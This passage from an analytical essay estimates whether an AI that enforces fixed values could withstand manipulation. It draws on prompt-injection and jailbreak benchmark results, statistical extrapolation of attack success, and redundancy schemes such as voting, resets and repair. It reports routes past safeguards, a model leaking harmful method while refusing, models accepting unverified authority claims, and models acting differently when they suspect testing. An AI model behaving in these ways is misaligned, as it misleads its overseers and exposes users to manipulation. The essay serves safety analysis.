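| Coding, first Shade attacker, no probes | 9.26% | 9.70% | 2.68% | 0.3% |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker, no probes | 56.87% | 86.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker, with probes | 12.80% | 34.09% | 18.21% | 15.76% |
| Computer use, Shade attacker, no probes | 0.07% | 2.50% | 0.18% | 2.25% |
| Browser use, human-made attacks, no probes | 2.64% | 6.04% | 2.09% | 0.28% |
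| Browser use, human-made attacks, all safeguards | 0% | 0.09% | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows differ only in the attacker, which was stronger in the second. The stronger attacker multiplied the success rate by 34 against Opus 5 and by 65 against Sonnet 5, a smaller model. Opus 5 had seemed more than three times as robust as Fable 5, but it was slightly less robust against the stronger attacker. That attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against both models, and in 38 against Fable 5.1.

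Anthropic considers this a useful stress test but much more permissive than real conditions. Attackers usually don't know exactly what system they face, and repeated attempts make them more likely to get caught. The first protection would be weak for a value-enforcing AI, since generations of people would have dealt with it and could share what they learned. The second might be strong, particularly if the regime punished people for trying.

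In the stronger coding test, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through an older model, Opus 4.8. To avoid helping hackers, Anthropic runs a classifier that diverts requests that look like hacking to Opus 4.8, and it diverted about 64% of the requests in this test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. This may not mean that Fable 5.1 is close to immune, because the classifier could have diverted the most dangerous attacks and left it with the easier ones. But a safeguard against one kind of misuse still sent attackers to a weaker model, and an institution that kept older AIs in service as backups might have a similar problem.

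Attack success rates have fallen the most in computer use. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface with extended reasoning on. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. Seven months later, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.07%, about 250 times lower than Opus 4.6's single-attempt rate, although the attackers in the two tests may not have been equally strong. In the February tests, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 attempts in a coding environment.

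By September the adaptive attacker had far more success against Fable 5.1 in coding than in computer use. The Gray Swan benchmark gave the opposite result for the same model, with a failure rate within 15 attempts of 4.1% in computer use and 0.3% in coding.

The browser test used attacks that professional red-teamers, who are paid to attack companies' systems, had developed while testing an older model, Opus 4.7. Each of the 110 environments allowed ten attempts. Of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1, 29 succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with all of them on. The Decoder had already reported a success rate of zero against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in July. In September, Opus 5 again had no failures with safeguards on, but it failed in seven of the 110 environments without them. The unprotected version exists only in testing, because the product always runs at least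 the probes. These are the most encouraging results so far for a robust enforcer, but 1,100 attempts without a failure are still compatible with a p many orders of magnitude above the required one.

### OpenAI's tests and jailbreaks

Other developers run different tests, so their figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that the companies publish different kinds of documents and use different benchmarks. OpenAI, for instance, had an internal test of connectors, which link a model to outside services.

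TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. About 0.05% of attacks made directly through the chat succeeded. Attacks made through tools and external content, which an AI judge would also face, succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests where users seek forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers that OpenAI adds around the model would presumably have blocked some of the remaining 8.5%, so the attack success rate for the complete system should be lower.

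Jailbreak tests also differ in whether the user sends one message or keeps talking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers these in separate sections, and the results can differ considerably. Anthropic tested how Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, handles harmful requests about elections. It responded harmlessly to 99.67% of single requests, but only 90% (±5 points) of its responses in longer conversations were appropriate. The two tests used different standards, since a response can be inappropriate without being harmful.

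In one of those longer conversations, a user kept rewording a request for a list of invented political supporters. Anthropic reports that the model kept refusing, but while explaining why, it described how someone could construct such a list. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat readier than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. That would be a serious weakness in an AI that had to decide who was entitled to change a constitution.

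### The distance from the requirement

Fable 5.1's 0.1% on the Gray Swan benchmark is among the lowest rates measured without special safeguards, and it covers a wide range of attacks. If we provisionally use this rate as p and assume that attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success reaches 50% after about ln 2 / p = 0.693 / 0.001 = 693 attempts. Attackers would make that many in 17 hours in the low scenario, one minute in the middle scenario, and less than a tenth of a second in the high scenario.

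To keep the cumulative risk to 1%, p would have to be about 7 million times smaller in the low scenario, 18 billion times smaller in the middle one and 36 trillion times smaller in the high one. These gaps range from about 7 to 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The choice of test makes little difference to this conclusion, because the rates for Fable 5.1 without probes run from 0.07% to 57%, a spread of less than three orders of magnitude.

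The requirement could still be met despite a gap of this size. If the rate in computer use kept falling 250-fold every seven months, as it appears to have done between February and September 2026, it would reach the level for the low scenario in under two years and the level for the high one in a little over three. But two tests are a poor basis for a trend. In coding, Gray Swan's stronger attacker also undid much larger gains than most developers make in a year. It raised the rate for Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning from 0.15% to 40.30% on the same scenarios, a nearly 270-fold increase.

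### Why the measured rates may be too high or too low

Most of the local failures counted in today's tests would never become lasting compromises. Anthropic checked every successful attack in its browser test by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

In the land registry example, one local failure in a million led to lasting compromise. If 0.1% of attempts cause a local failure, the p for lasting compromise is one in a billion. The cumulative risk in the low scenario would then be 7%, which some founders might accept. Keeping the risk to 1% would still require a p about 18,000 times smaller in the middle scenario and about 36 million times smaller in the high one. But the one-in-a-million figure is invented, so the real gap could be much wider or much narrower.

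The tested attacks are also stronger than the average real attempt would be. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models, while many people trying to manipulate a value-enforcing AI would be amateurs. If 99% of attempts had no chance of working, the average p would be a hundredth of the rate for serious attempts. That narrows the gap by only a factor of 100, and a calculation that counted only serious attempts would have to use the higher rate.

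Other features of the tests make the measured rates too low. The attackers had weeks or months rather than generations, and competition prizes are small compared with control over a society's laws. The fixed-set tests had no live attackers, and the testers only replayed attacks that had worked before. The adaptive attacker in the coding tests had learned from earlier Claude models and did not keep learning from the ones it was attacking. The jump from the first version of Shade to the second required only further training by one company, and a manipulator who stole a copy of the enforcer could train an attacker directly against it.

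A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, there was substantial evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected its behavior. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. The audits looked at general conduct rather than prompt injection, so they don't show that the attack success rates are wrong. But if a model is more careful when it thinks it is being tested, its failure rate in ordinary use will be higher than the published rate.

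The tests also cover only part of what an enforcer would have to withstand. In a typical injection scenario, the right response is obvious once the model notices that an instruction came from a stranger, and a program can check whether the model responded correctly. The petition from the family with the chapel could argue openly, without any hidden instruction, that the constitution, properly understood, lets them own 140 hectares. The registry's AI would fail if it found this argument convincing. To measure how often that happens, testers would need a judge that could tell a wrong reading of the constitution from a surprising but faithful one.

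## Extrapolating from a hundred attempts to trillions

The estimate that attackers would have an even chance of success against Fable 5.1 after 693 attempts assumes that each attempt is equally likely to work, however many have already failed. Test results can show whether this assumption holds if the testers recorded how often attacks had succeeded after one attempt, several and many. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and has since replaced, is a useful example because Gray Swan tested it with up to a hundred attempts. The newer benchmark results stop at 15, which is too few to reveal much at today's low success rates.

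### Where the formula overshoots

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent and each had a 4.7% chance, the success rate would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or 38%, within ten attempts and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or 99%, within a hundred. The prediction for ten attempts is slightly too high, but the one for a hundred is badly wrong, since it implies that attacks would fail in less than 1% of cases and they actually failed in 37%.

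The same thing happened with the other models in Anthropic's chart. Willison (2025) copied out their figures in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The table compares them with what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Model | One attempt | Within 10 | Formula for 10 | Within 100 | Formula for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | over 99.9% |
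| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |

Even an attacker that revises its attacks has a lower cumulative success rate than the formula predicts. In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 4.5, the Shade attacker's success rate rose from 0.3% on one attempt to 10% within 200 attempts, while the formula gives 45%.

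The likely explanation is that some targets are much harder than others. A target is one thing an attacker wants from the AI in one setting. The benchmark came from a spring 2025 competition with 44 targets, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). One target was to make an assistant disclose another patient's medical records. Another was to make a shopping agent buy a gun for a user despite having information that the user was 14. Attackers succeed on the easy targets within the first few attempts, so only the harder ones remain for later attempts.

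Suppose one of two targets never gives way and the other gives way half the time, so that the average p is 25%. The formula predicts a 44% success rate within two attempts, but the actual rate is zero for the first target and 75% for the second, which averages 37.5%. After twenty attempts the formula predicts almost 100%, but the true average is still only about 50%. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a paper on how language models reason under a limited budget, traces this kind of error to Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages of curved functions. Because (1 − p)^N curves upwards as p varies, its average over many targets is at least as high as its value at the average p. Putting the average p into the formula therefore tends to overstate how soon repeated attempts on one target succeed.

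*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines each target separately, using records of repeated attempts to jailbreak several models with 159 harmful requests. For each request, success approached certainty exponentially fast, as the formula predicts, but the average over all the requests approached it more slowly. So the formula seems sound for a target whose p is known and constant, but it gives wrong results when a single average p is used for targets with different values of p.

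### Immune targets and very hard ones

The founders of a value-enforcing AI would want to know about the 37% of targets that survived a hundred attempts. Suppose first that these targets are immune, with p exactly zero, and that each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success. The average p is then 4.7%, which matches the measured value. Within ten attempts per target, attackers succeed against 54% of the vulnerable targets, or 34% of all targets. Within a hundred, they succeed against practically all the vulnerable targets, or 63% of the total. This crude two-group model reproduces all three measured figures almost exactly.

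If the "immune" targets instead have a p of one in 10,000 and nothing else changes, the predictions become 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.3%. The last figure moves by less than half a percentage point. A benchmark of 44 targets couldn't detect that change, because a single target is worth 2.3 points. But the outcomes are very different at 10¹¹ attempts per target, about half the total in the middle scenario. True immunity would leave 37% of the targets uncompromised, whereas with a p of one in 10,000 each of those targets would face an expected ten million successes and none would survive. Half of them would already have been compromised after about 7,000 attempts.

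This is an instance of a general limit. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that a test with n attempts per target reveals the average success rate for any number of attempts up to n, but in general not beyond. Testing more targets, even an unlimited number, makes the results more precise but doesn't extend their range. They construct two populations of targets that give identical results at 64 attempts per target. Beyond that, the share of unbroken targets shrinks in proportion to the number of attempts in one population and eventually shrinks exponentially in the other.

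They also give a simple bound that holds however p is distributed. If the share of targets unbroken after n attempts is S, the share unbroken after a larger number k is between S^(k/n) and S. For Opus 4.5, S is 37% after 100 attempts, so the share unbroken after 10¹¹ attempts is between effectively zero (0.37 raised to the billionth power) and 37%, ignoring sampling error.

Shorter extrapolations can work better. Singh and Singh used public records of 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred maths and coding problems to see how precisely a smaller test could estimate the share unsolved after 1,000 attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, the highest and lowest possible shares differed by a factor of 1.5 for one set of problems and by more than 2,600 for another. With 64 attempts, the range for one set narrowed almost to a single value, because one problem was much harder than the rest. But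 going from 64 attempts to 1,000 is an increase of only about 16 times, while going from a hundred to 10¹¹ is an increase of a billion times.

Other evidence suggests that most of the surviving targets are very hard to break rather than immune. Participants in the 2025 competition made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, an average of about 1,900 for each target on each model. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, attacks succeeded repeatedly against every model on every target. Those models were weaker than Opus 4.5, but some of them must also have had targets that would have survived the first hundred attempts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the most robust model it tested resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% when the attacker had the full budget.

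The benchmark also had a limited supply of attacks. The original version contained 4,700, or about 107 for each target. If the Opus 4.5 test drew on a pool of similar size, a hundred attempts on each target nearly used it up, and a new attack might still succeed against the targets that resisted them all.

### Three ways to continue the curve

The data do not establish what happens beyond a hundred attempts, so forecasters have to make an assumption about the hardest targets. Recent work on jailbreaks has produced three.

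Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves for quantities between zero and one, with two parameters, α and β. A small α means that many targets have a p close to zero. After N attempts the survivors are mostly targets with a p below about 1/N, and under a Beta distribution the share of such targets shrinks as a power of N:

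share surviving ≈ C × N^(−α)

Here C is a constant that depends on α and β. If α is 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts leave a tenth as many survivors. This decline is far slower than the exponential one for a single target, but the number of survivors still approaches zero.

Feng and colleagues count the successes in a hundred attempts at each harmful request, find the α and β that make those counts most probable, and multiply the share surviving at a hundred by (100/N)^α. They tested this on 159 requests with three attack methods, two models and two automated judges. Their forecasts of the success rate within 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which took the success rate observed for each request as its true p, was off by 12.04 points because it treats every request that resisted the first hundred attempts as immune. In one combination of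 attack, model and judge, it predicted a success rate of 77%, while the Beta forecast was 89% and the actual rate was 93%. One attack method also did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so the attack with the higher single-attempt rate may not be the more dangerous one for a system that faces many attempts.

A Beta curve that matches the first and last Opus 4.5 figures has an α of about 0.37 and would leave roughly one target in 5,000 unbroken after 10¹¹ attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes the same model in terms of correlation. Two attempts on one target are correlated because they share its unknown p, and the correlation is 1/(α + β + 1). For this curve it is only about 0.11, but it lowers the success rate within a hundred attempts to 63%, from the 99% expected if attempts were independent.

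In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the power law is an illusion. In his model, p is approximately log-normal, meaning that its logarithm roughly follows a bell curve. Targets with an extremely small p are much rarer than under a Beta distribution, and each tenfold increase in attempts removes a larger proportion of the survivors than the last. He fitted the model to a hundred random variations of each of 400 harmful prompts, then tested it with 10,000 attempts per prompt. On two small open language models, its forecasts of the surviving share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta forecasts. The exponent, which would stay constant under a power law, rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off.

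A human check found that only 14% of the responses his main automated judge had flagged on one model were actually harmful, which weakens his measurements. But the log-normal forecasts also did better than the Beta ones with a stricter judge, so the comparison between the two curves probably stands. On a log-normal curve fitted to the Opus 4.5 figures, well under one in a trillion targets remain unbroken after 10¹¹ attempts.

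The third possibility is that no target has a p below some minimum. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that success followed roughly a power law when they repeatedly sampled a model's answers. When they added specially crafted hostile text to the prompts, the share of prompts surviving began to fall exponentially for weaker models, while a stronger model kept to the power law. They attribute the exponential decline to the hostile text leaving even the safest prompts with some irreducible chance of an unsafe answer. The share surviving k attempts then behaves like k^(−ν) × e^(−μk), where ν plays the role of α, and μ is approximately the smallest p of any target. The exponential factor has little effect until k approaches 1/μ, but dominates soon afterwards. At 10¹¹ attempts, a minimum of one in a billion would reduce the survivors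 to less than one in 10⁴³, while a minimum of one in a trillion would remove only about a tenth of them.

Biroli considers the crossover a side effect of testing on a limited set of prompts. Any finite set has a hardest prompt, and once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the curve follows that prompt's exponential decline. When he repeated the analysis on random subsets of his prompts, the crossover came later in the larger ones, which supports his explanation. But his model covers random variations of a prompt, not optimised attacks, so it may not explain all of what Halder and colleagues saw. The dispute may matter less for a value-enforcing AI. Courts and registries make a finite number of kinds of decision, so unless some of these are immune, there is a hardest one with a p above zero, and the exponential decline is real.

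| Assumption about the hardest targets | Share unbroken after 10¹¹ attempts each |
|---|---|
| 37% are immune | 37% |
| 37% have a p of one in 10,000 | none |
| p follows a Beta distribution | about one in 5,000 |
| p follows a log-normal distribution | less than one in a trillion |
| no p is below one in a billion | less than one in 10⁴³ |

The Opus 4.5 figures don't help much in choosing between these models. When fitted to the first and last figures, the Beta distribution predicts a success rate within ten attempts of about 28%, and the log-normal predicts 22%. The measured rate was 33.6%. The two-group model fits best, but with only 44 targets, the measured rate could easily be off by seven points.

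Good performance on longer tests doesn't show that the forecasts hold at 10¹¹ attempts either. Feng and colleagues checked their forecasts up to 1,000 attempts and Biroli up to 10,000, so 10¹¹ is a hundred million times the first limit and ten million times the second. Halder and colleagues would need about a billion attempts per target to find a minimum p of one in a billion.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain how a curve can fit the data well and still give a wrong forecast. Suppose the surviving share after N attempts is the sum of two terms, 1/N and 0.001/N^0.1. At a hundred attempts the first term is 0.01 and the second is about 0.0006, so a forecaster who sees only the total will fit the first. At 10¹¹ attempts the first term is 10⁻¹¹ and the second is about 0.00008, eight million times larger. A small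 group of unusually resistant targets can therefore be hard to detect in a test but account for nearly all of the survivors later.

Kazdan and colleagues favour the Beta distribution, but they point out that their method assumes fresh attempts with a fixed chance of success. It excludes attackers who use each failure to design the next attempt. The forecasts by Feng and colleagues and by Biroli have the same limitation. At best, these curves describe attackers who keep trying without learning, whereas people who wanted to change a constitution would almost certainly learn from their failures.

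### One target or many

The calculation so far has assumed that every attempt has the same target, and the surviving share has been the chance that a randomly chosen target holds out. Some manipulators care about only one target. The family with the chapel wants its own 140 hectares and gains nothing if somebody else talks the tax office into a refund. But the founders' claim of lock-in fails if anybody lastingly compromises any important value.

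When attempts are spread over many targets, the simple formula applies again. Suppose somebody makes a hundred attempts on Opus 4.5, each on a new target picked at random from a supply so large that none repeats. Each attempt then has a 4.7% chance of success regardless of how the others went, because a failure on one target is no evidence about how hard the next one is. The chance of at least one success is 99%, compared with 63% for a hundred attempts on a single target.

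A real institution has a limited list of targets, but the result is much the same. If N attempts are divided evenly over the list, the chance that none succeeds is close to e^(−pN), where p is now the average over the list. Very hard targets offer protection only by lowering that average. Even immune targets help little unless every target is immune. If each target independently has a 37% chance of being immune, the chance that ten targets are all immune is about one in 20,000.

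The limits calculated earlier for p therefore still apply to the average. They may be too generous, since manipulators have no reason to divide their efforts evenly. Suppose an enforcer makes a thousand kinds of decision, of which 999 are immune and the last has a p of one in a billion. The average is then one in a trillion. In the middle scenario, attempts spread evenly over all thousand kinds would give a cumulative risk of about 17%. If manipulators identify the weak kind and direct every attempt at it, they can expect about 180 successes.

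The number of separate targets an enforcer has is not obvious. A million identical clerks handling the same kind of petition are probably closer to one target than to a million. A clerk that handles land and a clerk that handles inheritance are more plausibly two, although an argument that works on one may work on both. The number also depends on which decisions can lead to lasting compromise. If only the central interpreters can change what the system enforces, and they hear only a few kinds of question, the founders have few targets to defend. A slow decline in the survival of individual targets could then help them somewhat. But if any clerk's case notes can eventually change the interpretation, there are many targets, and the weakest matters most.

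### Uncertainty about p

The chance of survival may also fall more slowly than the formula suggests because nobody knows what p is, and manipulators can't get around this by changing targets. This uncertainty is the forecaster's and is separate from the chance that p describes. Further attempts resolve it rather than drawing a new value of p each time.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular enforcer has no reachable weakness, meaning that no input anyone could actually submit would lead to lasting compromise. She thinks there is an 80% chance that it has one, in which case each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. Over 10¹¹ attempts, an enforcer with a weakness is virtually certain to fail, so her cumulative risk is 80%. It would still be 80% after 10²⁰ attempts, because the 20% chance that there is no reachable weakness doesn't depend on the number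 of attempts.

She would be wrong to average the two possibilities first. The average p is eight in ten million, which over 10¹¹ attempts gives 80,000 expected successes and a cumulative risk of nearly 100%. This is the same error as using one average p for targets that differ.

The example weakens the objection that repeated attempts make failure nearly certain. To conclude that, we would have to be nearly certain that p is above some level, and a large N can't establish this. But an 80% risk of losing the values is still far too high for a claim of lock-in. To keep the risk to 1%, the engineer would have to be 99% sure that there was no reachable weakness, or that p was too small to matter.

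Whether even 20% is reasonable depends on the design. That figure looks optimistic for an AI that reads free text, as the tested models do, because attackers in the public competitions broke every model they tried. It is more plausible for a registry that accepts only a plot's size and location, because the list of possible entries is finite. Even then, the weakness might be elsewhere, such as with whoever writes the form.

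Few people would be sure that p is either zero or one in a million. Someone with very little idea of its value might think it equally likely to fall in any factor of ten between 10⁻³ and 10⁻²³. The cumulative risk is then roughly the probability that p is larger than 1/N, which is about 26% in the low scenario, 43% in the middle one and 59% in the high one. The high scenario has five million times as many attempts as the low one, but its risk is only 33 percentage points higher because each tenfold increase in attempts adds about five points. The lower end of the range is arbitrary, and moving it changes all three results. With beliefs this vague, the forecast depends more on the smallest p the forecaster considers than on how many people will try to manipulate the AI.

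Experience would narrow the range. If the engineer's system withstood a million attempts, and neither the system nor the attempts had changed in kind, she should raise her 20% to about 40%. After ten million, she should be more than 99.9% sure that the one-in-a-million weakness did not exist. But she would have learned almost nothing about a weakness with a p of one in ten billion, which was not one of her two possibilities. Such a weakness would very probably produce no successes in ten million attempts, but it would produce about ten in 10¹¹.

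## How independent copies, resets and repair change the result

A government run by a value-enforcing AI would probably have many copies of it, and could compare them with one another, restart them, or keep some of them away from the public. Finnveden and colleagues rely on such measures when they argue that an institution could keep its values fixed even if individual AI systems in it sometimes changed theirs. Manipulators would then have to do more than fool one copy, and how much harder that is depends on whether an input that fools one copy is likely to fool the others.

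### What the institution could do

The simplest measure is to restart copies often from a version that the institution has tested thoroughly. A copy that runs for an hour has little time to stray, and testers only have to check inputs short enough to fit into that hour. However, each restart erases whatever the copy learned. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that an institution couldn't act competently if it constantly reset everything, so they would reserve frequent resets for tasks that need little memory. That would probably include a land clerk's work but not a diplomat's. Resets also don't make the AI any harder to fool, so a petition that persuades the clerk today may well persuade a fresh copy tomorrow.

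When work depends on long experience, copies with less exposure could supervise the experienced ones. A supervisor that has read little may not know whether each of an expert's decisions is right, but it could still veto the catastrophic ones. In research, one copy might spend months on a problem while fresher copies approve every new design. This makes research slower and more expensive. The supervisors also see some of the same material, and one that must read a persuasive petition to judge it may be persuaded too. Finnveden and colleagues hope that tools for reading an AI's internal activity would let a supervisor notice a change of goals without seeing the argument behind it, though they are unsure how well the tools will work.

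They also suggest that even a few testers who suspect an input has corrupted the rest should be able to have everyone reset. A manipulator would then have to fool every tester instead of most of them. The drawback is false alarms. If each of ten testers independently objects to one sound decision in a hundred, together they hold up almost one sound decision in ten.

For important decisions, the institution could start many copies of the original AI and give each a different summary of the case, with the arguments in a different order, to catch verdicts that depend on the presentation. But somebody has to write the summaries, and Finnveden and colleagues note that a summary that leaves something out can easily make a good decision sound terrible. They would also let the copies discuss the case with one another. That seems risky before a vote, because a copy persuaded by a bad argument may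 repeat it to the rest, so it would be safer to have them vote first and talk afterwards.

If an argument keeps corrupting the copies that read it, the institution could build a weaker AI to recognise that argument and keep it out. A very cautious institution could go further and stop everyone, including its own AIs, from investigating unnecessary technologies and philosophical ideas. Its values could then survive even if careful reflection would have shown them to be incoherent. The society would remain ignorant as a result, and if technological progress stopped too early, the institution might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

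Another option is to restrict people. In the extreme case, a loyal AI would watch each person all the time. In 2022, Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 per person per year. They expected this cost to shrink to a small part of the economy as computing became cheaper and AI made society richer. Even then, constant surveillance would take away people's privacy, and it would give every citizen an AI that has to listen to them, and so another copy they could try to manipulate.

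Finnveden and colleagues raise an ethical objection to their own proposals. It would be seriously wrong to subject human minds to frequent resets and some of the tests, and AI systems may have moral status too, in which case an institution like this might be a moral catastrophe. They leave the question open, but they think that what harms an AI could differ a lot from what harms a person, and that designers might be able to build minds that resets do not harm. They also point out that unscrupulous founders might use these methods anyway, so the methods matter to a forecast even if nobody should use them.

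### The arithmetic of voting

In theory, voting gives by far the largest improvement. Suppose that three copies judge every petition and the majority decides, and that each copy fails independently 0.2% of the time, about twice Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark. The chance that exactly two copies fail is 3 × 0.002² × 0.998, and the chance that all three fail is 0.002³. The majority therefore fails with a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, or once in about 83,000 attempts, compared with once in 500 for a single copy.

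In larger panels, nearly all the risk comes from a bare majority failing. With 11 copies, six have to fail. There are 462 ways to choose six of the 11, so the chance is about 462 × 0.002⁶, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. With 15 copies, eight have to fail and there are 6,435 ways to choose them, so the chance is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸.

| Copies voting | Chance that the majority fails | Scenarios in which this keeps the risk to 1% |
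|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻³ | none |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | none |
| 7 | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | none |
| 9 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | low |
| 11 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | low and middle |
| 15 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | all three |

Fifteen copies, each no better than today's models, would meet a requirement that no single model comes close to meeting. Each extra pair of copies makes the majority about 140 times less likely to fail, so the required number of copies grows only with the logarithm of N. The high scenario has five million times as many attempts as the low one but needs just six more copies.

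The mathematics goes back to von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), which showed how to build a dependable computer from parts that sometimes fail. His basic method was to feed the same data into three identical machines and take the majority result. He assumed that the part counting the votes can fail too. If it fails more than one time in six, repeated voting gradually makes the output no better than a coin toss. Below that threshold, the error rate settles slightly above the counter's failure rate, so a panel of judges can be no more reliable than whatever counts its votes. This limit may matter little for an enforcer, because the counter could be a short program that never reads a petition, although a hacker might still attack it.

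Von Neumann gave the example of a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds, that should run for eight hours between errors. In that time the tubes perform 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, which is between the numbers of attempts in the middle and high scenarios. He estimated that if each basic part failed 0.5% of the time, the machine would have to carry every signal on 14,000 parallel lines. This is far more than 11 or 15 because he protected every step of a long computation and assumed that the voting parts were as unreliable as the rest. But adding a quarter more lines would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable.

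Later work showed that, even in the worst case, a machine built from unreliable parts needs more parts than one built from perfect parts by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the size of the computation. *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (Pippenger, 1985) showed that a constant factor is enough for almost all logical functions. *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis, 1991) proved that the logarithmic factor is unavoidable for at least one function, parity, which reports whether the number of ones in the input is odd. Parity is especially sensitive because changing any one input reverses the answer.

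These results all assume that parts fail independently and at a fixed rate. Von Neumann called the fixed rate unrealistic, since a part may fail more often on some inputs than on others. This is a serious problem for an AI that reads petitions, because it may fail more often on some petitions than on others.

### Repair

Voting protects a single decision, but compromised copies can accumulate over the years unless something restores them. Similarly, information stored in a computer built from unreliable parts decays unless the machine actively maintains it (Gács, 1986).

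Suppose three copies interpret the constitution. On average, manipulators compromise each copy once a year, and the institution restores it in an hour. The compromises happen at random and independently of each other. A single compromised copy does no lasting harm, because the other two outvote it. But if two are compromised at once, they can impose their reading on everyone else, including whoever does the restoring, and the compromise then becomes lasting.

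With three sound copies, one of them is compromised three times a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so each of the other two has about a 1 in 8,760 chance of being compromised during the hour before the first one recovers. Two copies are therefore compromised at the same time at a rate of 3 × 2/8,760 per year, or about once every 1,460 years.

With five copies, three have to be compromised at the same time. A first compromise happens five times a year, and the chance that one of the other four copies is compromised before the first recovers is 4/8,760. Two repairs are then under way, so the first finishes after half an hour on average. The chance that one of the remaining three copies is compromised within that time is 3/(2 × 8,760). Multiplying these three numbers gives about 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or once in 2.6 million years.

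Over 500 years, three copies would have a 29% risk of lasting compromise and five would have a 0.02% risk. Over the million years that Finnveden and colleagues consider, five copies would have a 32% risk. Adding just two more copies, for a total of seven, would raise the mean time to failure to nearly five billion years and lower the risk to 0.02%.

The results are very sensitive, however, to how often copies are compromised and how quickly they are repaired. If manipulators made a thousand attempts a day on each copy and 0.1% succeeded, they would compromise each copy about once a day. Three copies would then last about five days, and five copies about 25. If each copy were still compromised once a year but took a month to repair, three copies would last about three years. A month is plausible for a manipulation that nobody has noticed. Routine resets help in such cases because the institution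 can carry them out without knowing which copies are compromised.

Repair also has to cover any memory the copies keep. Von Neumann warned that a machine whose outputs feed back into it can store a mistake and keep repeating it. The land registry, for example, would have to correct its case notes as well as restart its clerks.

The assumption that compromises happen at unrelated times is harder to defend. A manipulator who finds an argument that works on one interpreter has no reason to wait months before trying it on the next. If the manipulator tries it on all three within the same hour, even a fast repair may come too late.

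### When copies fail together

Finnveden and colleagues consider independence a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger events, such as a meteor that hits a computer and affects every bit at once. They suggest voting to correct drift that is effectively random. An argument that exploits a flaw shared by every copy is more like the meteor, because it could affect all the copies at once.

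A 0.2% failure rate could mean that every petition has a 0.2% chance of fooling each copy independently, in which case 15 copies will almost never fail together. It could also mean that 0.2% of petitions fool every copy and the rest fool none, in which case 15 copies fail as often as one. A test that shows each petition to only one copy cannot distinguish these cases. Majority voting can even make failure more likely if a petition is persuasive enough. A petition that fools a single copy on 60% of readings would fool a majority of 15 independent copies 79% of the time.

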